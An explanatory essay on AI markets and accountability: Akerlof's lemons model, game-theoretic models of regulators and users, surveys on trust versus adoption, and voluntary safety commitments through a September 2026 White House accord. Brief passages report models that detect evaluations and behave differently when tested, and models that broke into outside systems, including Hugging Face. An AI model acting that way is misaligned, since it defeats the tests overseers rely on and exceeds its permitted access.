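In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can ruin a market, using the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. Suppose that a careful AI product is worth 100 to buyers and costs 70 to make, while a careless one is worth 20 and costs very little. If buyers could tell them apart, careful firms could charge anything from 70 to 100. If they can't, they will pay only what a product is worth on average. Where *p* is the share of products that are careful:

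*price = 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p*

Careful firms cover their costs only if the price is at least 70, so *p* has to be at least 0.625. At 0.7 the price is 76 and they make 6 on each sale. At 0.6 the price is 68 and they lose 2. When they lose money, some of them leave the market, which lowers *p* and the price, so more leave. Eventually only careless products remain, at a price of 20, even though buyers would happily have paid 90 for a careful one.

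Sellers can show that their products are good by offering warranties, which cost more for sellers of bad products, or buyers can hire an inspector. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) considers a regulator that certifies quality for free. Every seller except those with the worst cars then wants a certificate, so buyers can infer that a seller without one has one of the worst cars.

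Certification usually costs something. Suppose an audit costs 15 and half the products are careful:

| | Price of a careful product | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Audit that careless firms cannot pass | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Audit that every firm passes | 60 | 85 | −25 |

The strict audit restores the market, although it uses up half of the 30 that each careful sale would otherwise be worth. The audit that everyone passes is worse than none if the law requires it or buyers shun products without it, because careful firms then pay 15 for a certificate that gives buyers no information. These firms now need a price of 85, so they leave once *p* falls below 0.8125 instead of 0.625. At *p* = 0.7, they would stay in the market without any audit but leave it with this one.

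Most real audits would fall between these extremes. If half the products come from careful firms and every careless firm applies, the audit has to reject about 77% of the careless applicants for careful firms to break even.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests despite polluting more than the rules allowed. Regulators had the cars and could have discovered the excess emissions by testing differently, according to *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018). AI firms may have faults that are even harder to find. *AI Certification* (2021) describes "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot detect without inside information. An example would be whether a developer left its worst test results out of a system card.

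Real buyers don't behave quite as Akerlof's model assumes. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, gave participants a pool of ten AI systems, some of them bad, and let them delegate decisions such as spotting fake hotel reviews. With no information about quality, people used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. So a market full of bad AI systems might keep selling them instead of collapsing.

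Telling participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. A group that saw both measures also avoided bad systems, but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about a fifth less than they could have. The experiment was a simulation with simple tasks, but it suggests that good information can keep people from trusting bad systems and still leave them trusting good ones too little.

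### Models with a regulator

In the lemons example, the auditor always does its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who also follow their own interests. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better instead of working out the best strategy. Each encounter involves a user, a developer and a regulator.

| Player | Choice | Gain from cooperating |
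|---|---|---|
| User | Trust and use the product, or avoid it | *b*[*y* + *e*(1 − *y*)] |
| Developer | Follow the safety rules, or ignore them | *uxz* − *c* |
| Regulator | Enforce the rules, or save the effort | −*k* − *vx*(1 − *y*) |

Here *x* is the share of users who trust, *y* is the share of developers who comply, and *z* is the share of regulators who enforce. A safe product brings the user a benefit *b*, and an unsafe one brings a fraction *e* of that benefit, where *e* is negative if the product does harm. Safety costs the developer *c*, and a developer caught breaking the rules loses *u*. Enforcement costs the regulator *k*, plus *v* for each developer it punishes.

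Regulators always lose more than they gain by enforcing the rules, so they stop. Developers then stop complying, however large the penalty, because it is no longer enforced. Users abandon unsafe products if they are harmful, but keep using them if they are merely worse than safe ones.

One remedy is to reward regulators for catching offenders, but the rewards shrink as more developers comply. With the values used in one set of simulations, and with every user trusting, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are breaking the rules. Once most comply, regulators enforce less, unsafe products return, and the cycle restarts. The paper's equations don't support its claim that, for harmful products, universal trust and compliance can last without enforcement. In those equations, a developer that complies when nobody enforces loses *c* and gains nothing.

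A better remedy is for users to trust a product only if the regulator has a good reputation. Because regulators receive funding only when people adopt AI, a lazy regulator then loses its income. According to the paper's equations, trust, compliance and enforcement support one another under this remedy as long as the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement. With funding set at 4, the remedy worked at an enforcement cost of 0.5 but not at 5. At the higher cost, users could end up worse off because they avoided imperfect products that would have been useful to them.

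In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the earlier model, object that it treats trust as a single decision to adopt. In their own model, a user deals with the same developer repeatedly, and trusting means checking less often. For example, a user might check each of the first ten uses of a product and, if all goes well, one use in ten after that, which is about 19 checks over a hundred uses.

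If every developer is safe, users who never check do slightly better than those who do, because checking takes time or money. Others copy them, and checking declines. A developer whose users never check gains from skimping on safety unless the penalty is larger than the cost of safety. If checking takes little time or money, a wary user can try a product and leave after one bad result instead of avoiding AI altogether. The model has three possible outcomes: unsafe products that nobody uses, unsafe products that many people use, or safe products that many people use. The last occurs when penalties exceed the cost of safety and checking takes little enough time or money that users can still do it occasionally.

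Each model leaves out a difficulty that the other includes. In *Trust AI Regulation?* users learn the regulator's reputation without effort, and in *Trust or Check?* the penalty is applied reliably, with no regulator who might fail to enforce it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) partly addresses the first omission by adding journalists and other commentators as a fourth player. The payoffs leave out people who are harmed by an AI product they never chose to use. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that users in their model cannot choose between products and that it does not fully capture the race between AI companies. They also call for tests against real-world evidence. The models are useful for identifying missing incentives, such as when a regulator has no reason to act, but their numbers are not forecasts.

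### Should anyone trust a company at all?

Vague uses of the word "trust" don't discredit precise ones, though a sceptic may say that "trustworthy AI" is mostly a marketing phrase. Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who talks about trusting an AI should state what they trust it to do. A promise not to train on a pharmacy's conversations is specific enough to check, but "we take safety seriously" is too vague. O'Neill observed that misplaced trust is "quite valuable to those in the business of duping others". A firm can gain customers' trust by publishing a page of principles without changing its product, but that trust would be unwarranted by the test of Jacovi and colleagues.

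Another objection is that customers should rely on companies and check them, but never trust them. Philosophers do distinguish reliance from trust. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses Katherine Hawley's view that trust involves a commitment. Someone used to a colleague bringing her lunch can be disappointed when he stops, but she has reason to feel betrayed only if he had committed to bringing it. On this view, people can only rely on a language model, since it has made no commitment to them. Its developer has usually made many commitments, so the concept of trust does apply to the firm.

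The sceptic can accept that and still prefer checks and penalties, which make cooperation possible without trust. This is sound advice where checks take little time or money. But a pharmacist who rechecked every answer would save no time by using the app, and a pharmacy that pays an auditor instead has to trust the auditor. In a passage published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill uses the old question of who will guard the guardians to make this point that no guarantee is complete, so people have to trust somebody eventually.

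More checking doesn't always help people judge whom to trust. O'Neill noted in her 2009 lecture that two or three decades of stricter accountability had coincided with falling public trust, partly because much of the resulting paperwork, such as medical consent forms, was unintelligible to the people it was meant to inform. A 200-page system card could have the same fault. A bank customer can quickly compare a fee with a price list, but to judge an AI developer's account of its own safety tests, she needs someone who can understand the evidence and has no reason to flatter the firm.

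## Does trust decide whether people and businesses adopt AI?

Researchers and consultants often say that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. Edelman, a public relations firm, called trust "essential to the next phase of growth" in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, wrote that trust "underpins the acceptance and sustained adoption of AI". Edelman has an interest in the claim because it advises companies on trust, as does the accounting firm KPMG, which advises companies on AI and helped to fund the second study. But the University of Melbourne ran that study independently.

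The claim matters for accountability because distrust costs an AI firm very little unless it makes customers leave. If they do leave, a firm that behaves badly will lose money even when no regulator acts.

### What people say they trust

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,001 in each country. They asked how willing people were to trust AI systems, meaning to rely on their output or share information with them. This is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust. Only 46% were willing, with 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. More people agreed that AI systems were accurate and helpful (65% on average) than that they were safe and ethical (52%).

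A person can trust a chatbot and distrust the company behind it, so some American surveys include separate questions about companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. The full results are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). The table also includes a poll by YouGov (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

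| Trust in what? | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | 46% willing to trust, 35% unwilling, 19% neither |
| AI in general | YouGov, US | 58% trust it little or not at all |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, US | 33% have at least some confidence, 59% little or none |
| Businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup, US | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" |
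| Government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, US | 25% have at least some confidence, 67% little or none |

None of the American questions is about AI developers alone. Someone answering Gallup's question might be thinking of an insurer that uses AI to assess claims. Gillespie and colleagues did ask about big technology companies, naming examples such as OpenAI and Google. In advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence that these companies would develop and use AI in the public's interest. The American figure was lower, somewhere between 46% and 60%, but still well above Pew's 33%. Some of that difference may come from the wording, because "moderate" was the middle of a five-point scale and an easy choice for anyone without a strong opinion.

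Americans have even less confidence in the government than in companies, and the share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. Knowles and Richards thought the public's trust in AI depended on a regulatory system that visibly works, which few Americans seem to think they have.

### Use has grown without trust

Within a single survey, people who trust AI use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If trust and use were both yes-or-no questions, with 46% of people willing to trust AI and 66% using it regularly, that correlation would mean that roughly 90% of the people who trusted AI used it, compared with 45% of everyone else.

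That is a big gap, but trust may not be the cause. More than 80% of people under 35, people with high incomes and people with AI training used AI regularly, compared with less than half of people aged 55 or over, people with low incomes and people without training. The groups that used AI more also trusted it more. A young consultant might use AI because it suits her job and trust it because she has had training. Making her trust it more would then not change how much she uses it. Expecting or experiencing benefits from AI was also correlated with use, at about 0.4, almost as strongly as trust was.

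Changes over time are harder to reconcile with the claim that adoption depends on trust. The Melbourne team surveyed 17 countries in both 2022 and 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees who used it at work, even rarely, rose from 54% to 67%. In Brazil, the share of employees who trusted AI at work fell from 77% to 56%, while the share who used it rose. These trust figures include people who don't use AI, so sceptical new users alone can't explain the fall.

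In the US, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in companies on AI in both 2024 and 2026. Over those two years, the share using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed the question slightly. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reports that trust in businesses rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. It then slipped to 27% in 2026. The share of Americans using ChatGPT still rose every year, from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026.

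Young Americans fit the claim especially poorly. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 or over. But Gallup found that only 20% of adults under 30 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier. They are also more likely than older people to expect AI to be bad for society. Hungary shows the opposite pattern. More than half of Hungarians were willing to trust AI, but Hungary ranked third from last among the 47 countries for using it at work.

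### Why people use what they distrust

More than a billion people use AI, and many people say they distrust it. Surveys show that these groups overlap. In Pew's survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 59% had little or no confidence in companies, so at least 8% were in both groups. The minimum overlap is larger in other surveys. In one, 66% of people used AI regularly, which included once every few months, and only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In YouGov's poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it, so at least 21% were in both groups.

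Some of this use involves little risk. A quarter of American adults use chatbots for fun, and a bad joke or a poor film recommendation does no harm. Someone can also trust a chatbot to summarise a long email while doubting that its maker will keep the email private. But low stakes can't explain all of the use, because 42% of chatbot users told Pew that they had sought medical advice from one, though they may have checked it with a doctor, and 20% had used one for emotional support.

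Usefulness explains adoption better than trust does. Among American chatbot users, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and only 9% said chatbots hurt it. Usefulness also seems to matter to people who don't use AI. Gillespie and colleagues asked the 27% of employees who never used AI at work why they didn't. The most common reason, given by 58%, was that AI was not helpful or necessary for their job. Only 12% of these non-users, or about 3% of all employees, said they didn't trust it.

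Distrust matters more among Americans who don't use chatbots at all. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues reported how 2,502 of them rated five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about their personal information for 54%, and distrust of the answers' accuracy for 45%. That last group is about 23% of all American adults, but the share who stay away because they doubt the answers is probably smaller, since respondents could pick several major reasons and someone with no interest in chatbots could easily cite inaccuracy too. In Australia, Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), a study done with Google, found that worries about personal data also kept some people from using AI, as did a lack of skills.

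Habit and default settings can lead people to use AI without considering whether they trust it. Sixty per cent of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots. Long-time users of a search engine get these summaries without ever deciding to adopt AI. Across the 47 countries, 90% of people used social media, but nearly half did not know that it relied on AI, so they can't have considered whether to trust that AI.

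A lack of alternatives is a weaker explanation, at least for chatbots. Adding up Pew's figures for seven products, from ChatGPT to Character.ai, suggests that the average American chatbot user uses more than two of them, so leaving one would be easy. But a person who distrusts every AI company equally gains nothing by switching.

Pressure at work plays some part in adoption. Almost half of employees in the Melbourne study worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Edelman found that 37% of American employees used it at least weekly in their jobs, while only 17% of Americans embraced the growing use of AI and 49% rejected it. But 63% of managers used AI regularly, compared with about a quarter of other staff. If employers were mainly forcing AI on reluctant workers, the people with the least say over their work would probably use it most. Perhaps managers use AI more because they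 write more emails and reports, which AI does well.

It is also possible that using AI leads people to trust it, rather than the reverse. Edelman argues that good experiences at work can transform people's trust in the technology. The Melbourne study offers some support, since employees who saw more benefits from AI at work also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.53). Across the population, though, more use has not brought more trust, as YouGov concluded about Americans after a December 2025 poll. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people have learned about AI's mistakes by using it and adjusted their trust accordingly. More than half of their respondents had experienced or seen inaccurate results. The surveys here mostly compare different people at each date. Following the same people for several years would help to settle whether use changes trust or trust changes use.

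### Would safeguards bring in more users?

If distrust does hold some people back, better safeguards might persuade them. Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether they would be more willing to trust an AI system under each of eight conditions, and on average 83% agreed. Agreement was highest for a right to opt out of having their data used (86%) and lowest for assurance by an independent third party (74%). For being clear about who is accountable if something goes wrong, it was 82%.

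People could give these answers without paying for the safeguard, waiting longer for a product or giving up a tool they liked. The question was whether they would be more willing to trust, so someone whose willingness rose from very low to fairly low could truthfully agree and still never use the product. People's behaviour at work also suggests some caution about these answers. About half of the employees who used AI had uploaded company information, such as sales figures or customer details, to a public AI tool. They may have taken less care with this information because it was their employer's.

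The study also estimates what drives trust, using structural equation modelling, a statistical method that fits several relationships to the survey answers at once. The researchers combined people's belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate with their confidence in the institutions using AI. This "institutional" factor had by far the largest effect on trust:

| Influence on trust | Estimated strength |
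|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards and confidence in institutions | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.11 |
| Worry about risks | −0.08 |

Trust in turn had an effect of 0.43 on acceptance. These results don't establish that stronger regulation brings more users. "Acceptance" here means approving of AI's use in society, and a person can approve of AI in hospitals without using a chatbot. All the answers come from a single survey at one time, so they can't show which attitude came first. One of the questions about safeguards was whether there were enough of them to make the person feel comfortable with AI. That is very nearly a question about trust, so a close relationship between the two is unsurprising.

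The model also measures beliefs about regulation, which may have little to do with the regulation itself. In the survey, 83% of people were not aware of any law or policy in their country that applied to AI, yet 43% considered the rules adequate. On those figures, at least roughly a quarter of people considered the rules adequate without knowing of any. A government could probably raise this kind of trust with an advertising campaign. Such trust would be unwarranted by the test of Jacovi and colleagues, who ask whether trust would fall if the thing trusted got worse.

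An experiment can give better evidence of causation. A company could show a certificate to a random half of its customers, then compare how much each half used the product and what they said about it. Erlei and colleagues did something similar in their hotel-review experiment, where information about quality made people less likely to use bad AI systems. An effective label should also reduce the use of bad products, so total adoption is a poor measure of whether a label works.

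### Business buyers

Unlike an ordinary user, a business can often negotiate protections in its contract, such as limits on where the supplier stores its data. It can therefore buy from a supplier it doesn't fully trust by making security, liability and reliability conditions of the sale.

Businesses have adopted AI quickly. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed twice, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% in 2022 to 71% in 2024. Worry about reliability did not always hold businesses back. The McKinsey survey that the CMA cited suggests that many were doing nothing about inaccuracy in 2023.

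Many employees use AI at work without waiting for their company to buy it. Of those who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and only 42% used tools that their employer provided, with some using both. Staff may paste customer records into one product while the company's security team spends months vetting another. Only about two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

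Banning generative AI does not appear to stop employees from misusing it. Among employees whose organisation had banned it, 67% reported using AI in ways that broke policies, for example by uploading sensitive information. The figure was 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The bans may not have caused the misuse, since a company might introduce one after discovering that staff were already uploading its files, and employees without an AI policy have fewer rules to break. Still, a company that rejects an AI product on security grounds can't assume that its staff will stop using AI.

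Some buyers do drop an AI supplier, as the US government dropped Anthropic. But the government is a powerful customer and left over the terms it insisted on, not because a product had proved unsafe.

### Do customers leave when trust falls?

The strongest version of the claim about trust would be that an AI firm loses customers after it breaks a promise or has a serious accident. National surveys show that falling trust has not stopped AI use from growing, but they are a crude test of this claim because a customer who leaves one chatbot for another still counts as an AI user. Figures for a single product are a slightly better test. The share of Americans using ChatGPT rose by ten percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, so new customers outnumbered any who left in anger. This increase does not show how much faster use might have grown if people had trusted OpenAI more.

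Distrust of particular companies can also grow while their products remain popular. In Australia, Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia's most trusted brand* reported growing distrust of AI brands, including OpenAI. Pew's survey took place five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it can't show whether that incident deterred anyone.

A good test would compare cancellations before and after a specific breach, at the firm responsible and at its competitors. It would also separate consumers from businesses. A person can stop using a free chatbot in a minute, while a bank that has built its customer service around one model may need months to replace it and may be tied to a contract. If the bank stays, the difficulty of leaving might explain that better than any remaining trust. A consumer who stays may have been unaffected by the breach or never heard about it.

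### Relying on AI too much

People who say they distrust AI do not necessarily check what it tells them. In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it (24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes). More than half said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work, and 72% said they had put in less effort because they knew they could rely on it. Over three-quarters of students said they had felt unable to complete their work without AI's help.

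These are self-reports, and people may understate habits that make them look lazy. The survey also can't distinguish over-reliance from sensible reliance. An employee who doesn't check the spelling in an AI-written memo would give the same answer as one who doesn't check the dose in a prescription, though the first is probably using her time well and the second is taking a serious risk.

Erlei and colleagues could tell the two apart in their experiment because they knew how accurate each AI system was. Participants relied too much on the systems when many were bad and they had no information about quality. An employee using a free chatbot is often in a similar position. Only 55% of people in the Melbourne study thought they could judge whether AI's answers were accurate, and presumably some of them could not.

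## Do AI firms keep the promises they make voluntarily?

Customers who continue to use products they distrust put little pressure on an AI firm to keep its promises. Even so, AI firms have made many voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make. In the United States, these commitments remain the federal government's main response to the dangers of the most capable models.

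### Arguments for and against self-regulation

A government can collect promises from a few companies in weeks, while a law can take years, and the technology may have changed by the time it passes. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters that progress in AI had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. Firms also know their models better than officials do. President Trump said the same month that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models".

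Promises are also more flexible than laws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that firms can try different ways of meeting a promise, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow the same practice in countries with different legal systems.

Voluntary promises can also become the basis for laws. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced the first major set of promises in July 2023, along with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI proposed federal rules in June 2026 that would build on recent and pending state laws. California law already requires large developers to publish safety documents that some of them first published voluntarily.

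The first argument against self-regulation is that it carries no penalty. Wang and colleagues note that a firm can decline to sign a commitment, sign it and do nothing, keep only part of it, or carry it out in a way that nobody can verify. Meanwhile, the public may think the problem is being dealt with. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses Bovens's definition of accountability to compare ways of governing AI. Rost rates the US medical device regulator "strong" on accountability, partly because it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Nobody has similar power over a firm that has only broken a voluntary promise.

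Competition makes promises harder to keep. Suppose two developers each promise eight weeks of safety tests before a release. If one quietly stops after two weeks, it can release its model six weeks early, and the other has to cut its own tests short or lose customers. A firm can also rewrite its own rule as soon as following it becomes expensive.

Some schemes are voluntary only in name. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argued that a voluntary government testing scheme amounted to compulsory licensing, because developers would take part "if you know what is good for you". The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives this some support. But pressure from officials is a poor substitute for law if the public can't see what the officials are asking for. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House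 and leading AI companies agreed on another voluntary framework in August 2026, and that the government kept its rulebook private.

Self-regulation makes most sense while nobody knows what good practice looks like, because a law might require the wrong practice. It makes less sense for practices that every careful firm already follows.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The 16 firms made eight promises:

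1. to have people inside and outside the firm red-team their models
2. to share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. to protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. to reward outsiders who report weaknesses
5. to help people recognise AI-made audio and images
6. to report publicly on what their models can and can't do
7. to research risks to society
8. to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

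The terms of the White House commitments were generous to the firms. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market. In September the White House changed the threshold to each signatory's own most powerful model. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI has since been revoked, but nobody cancelled the promises.

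### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues published the first comprehensive check in August 2025. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each firm had met each indicator, making 480 decisions in total. They used only what the firms had published by 31 December 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. *MIT Technology Review* had earlier contacted the first seven signatories and found a broadly similar pattern, with more progress on red teaming and watermarking than on sharing information.

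| Indicator | Firms that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every firm reported what its model could do, which also advertises the model. Firms did much worse on promises that did not help them attract customers.

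The worst result was for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 firms scored zero. This promise had three indicators: cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and the scores imply that Amazon and Google each met one. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%. (One passage in the study gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit the firms' scores.)

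#### How one promise became a score

The seventh promise included "empowering trust and safety teams", a vague phrase. Wang and colleagues gave a firm the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

Two researchers independently scored each firm, and each had to supply a source and a quotation. The whole group discussed and settled any disagreements. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Both had made safety assessments part of their launch preparations and authorised their teams to block malicious users.

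Across the study, the two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but two people awarding points at random at the same overall rate would agree about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises. If two people who have studied a promise closely can't agree on whether a firm kept it, the firm can easily claim that it did.

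#### Why the scores may be too low or too high

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the firm may still have acted. OpenAI did not get the point for trust and safety teams, for example, but it may have had a powerful team that it never described. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the firms had not agreed to publish proof of what they did. They also had a good reason not to describe in detail how they protected model weights, since this would help a thief. Some of the 11 firms that scored zero on protecting weights barely developed models, so they had few weights to protect.

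Other scores are probably too generous. Eight firms made no models that produced audio or images, yet each received all four points for labelling such material. This raised a firm's total by about 13 percentage points. A firm with 11 points out of 30 (36.7%) would have had 7 out of 26 (27%) if labelling had been excluded from both its score and the maximum.

The researchers also gave credit for good steps even when a firm's other actions undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of some child abuse. All the evidence came from the firms, which prefer to publish what makes them look good.

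The study can't show whether the promises changed the firms' behavior. The seven firms that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were closer to the promises. If so, part of a high score reflects what a firm would have done anyway.

### The Seoul commitments

The next major promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were more specific. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each firm promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model becomes dangerous. The firms also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

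Under a safety framework, a developer first sets a threshold, such as a model that could significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that ability, for instance by comparing how well people plan the task with and without the model. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place before release.

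Anthropic, which published the first well-known framework in September 2023, gave an early example. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the framework's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with extra filters against questions about such weapons and tighter security for the weights. About a week earlier, however, it had amended that security standard, which it sets itself, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

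Even if a firm never changes its rules, its tests are a weak point. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A model that stays below a threshold in testing might therefore cross it in use.

The Seoul deadline makes one part of compliance easy to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. All 12 were among the 20 signatories, so by METR's count eight signatories had not published one. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft in time for the Paris summit but missed its own deadline for the final version, which it published in August 2025.

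Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to keep. In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria go well beyond what the firms had promised in Seoul, and the scores measure the documents, not the firms' conduct. But they suggest that many frameworks omitted practices that are standard in other dangerous industries.

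It is harder to establish whether firms followed their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The text of the promises didn't settle the dispute. Firms were meant to be open about how they were carrying out their promises, but the text set no date for publishing test results and allowed exceptions for sensitive commercial information.

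### How firms have changed their frameworks

Developers have revised their frameworks in both directions since Seoul.

| Firm and date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The overall risk would already have changed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some models used only inside the company | New research on manipulation, and the risks of large-scale internal use |
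| Anthropic, February 2026 | It dropped its promise to hold back a model whatever its competitors did, and added regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap | If careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |

OpenAI attached conditions to its change. It would first confirm that the risks really had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

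Anthropic's revision matters most because its earlier policy was the best-known example of a firm binding itself. The company argued, with some merit, that if it stopped while less careful competitors carried on, customers would move to them and the world might be no safer. But the earlier promise was supposed to survive competition. A promise to hold back a dangerous model unless others are selling one does very little in a crowded market. It is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which the firms made no exception for competitors in their promise not to deploy.

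Not every revision weakens a firm's commitments. Google DeepMind's new threshold covered a danger that its earlier framework had missed, and Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders more to examine than a pledge alone does. A 2023 policy left unchanged would by now contain obsolete tests. Revisions are suspicious when they loosen a rule just as a model is about to trigger it.

### The accord of September 2026

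On 29 September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

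The accord, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. The signatories state that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", in a passage quoted by Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The fullest account of its four points comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

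1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
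4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the firm fixes what they find.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it requires an outsider to look at a firm's controls and report to directors, who can question managers and dismiss them. Under the 2023 commitments, each firm judged for itself whether it had done what it promised. The accord's arrangement is at least the beginning of a forum in Bovens's sense.

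However, the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. One firm could hire a demanding evaluator and give it full access, while another could hire the consultants who designed its controls and have them check only a small part of the system. Both could say they had met the third point. The criticism is correct, although Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

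As Mascellino describes them, none of the four points sets a danger threshold or requires a firm to withhold a model. The auditor's report goes to the board, so a firm could meet all four without the public learning what the auditor found. The White House also didn't announce any means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

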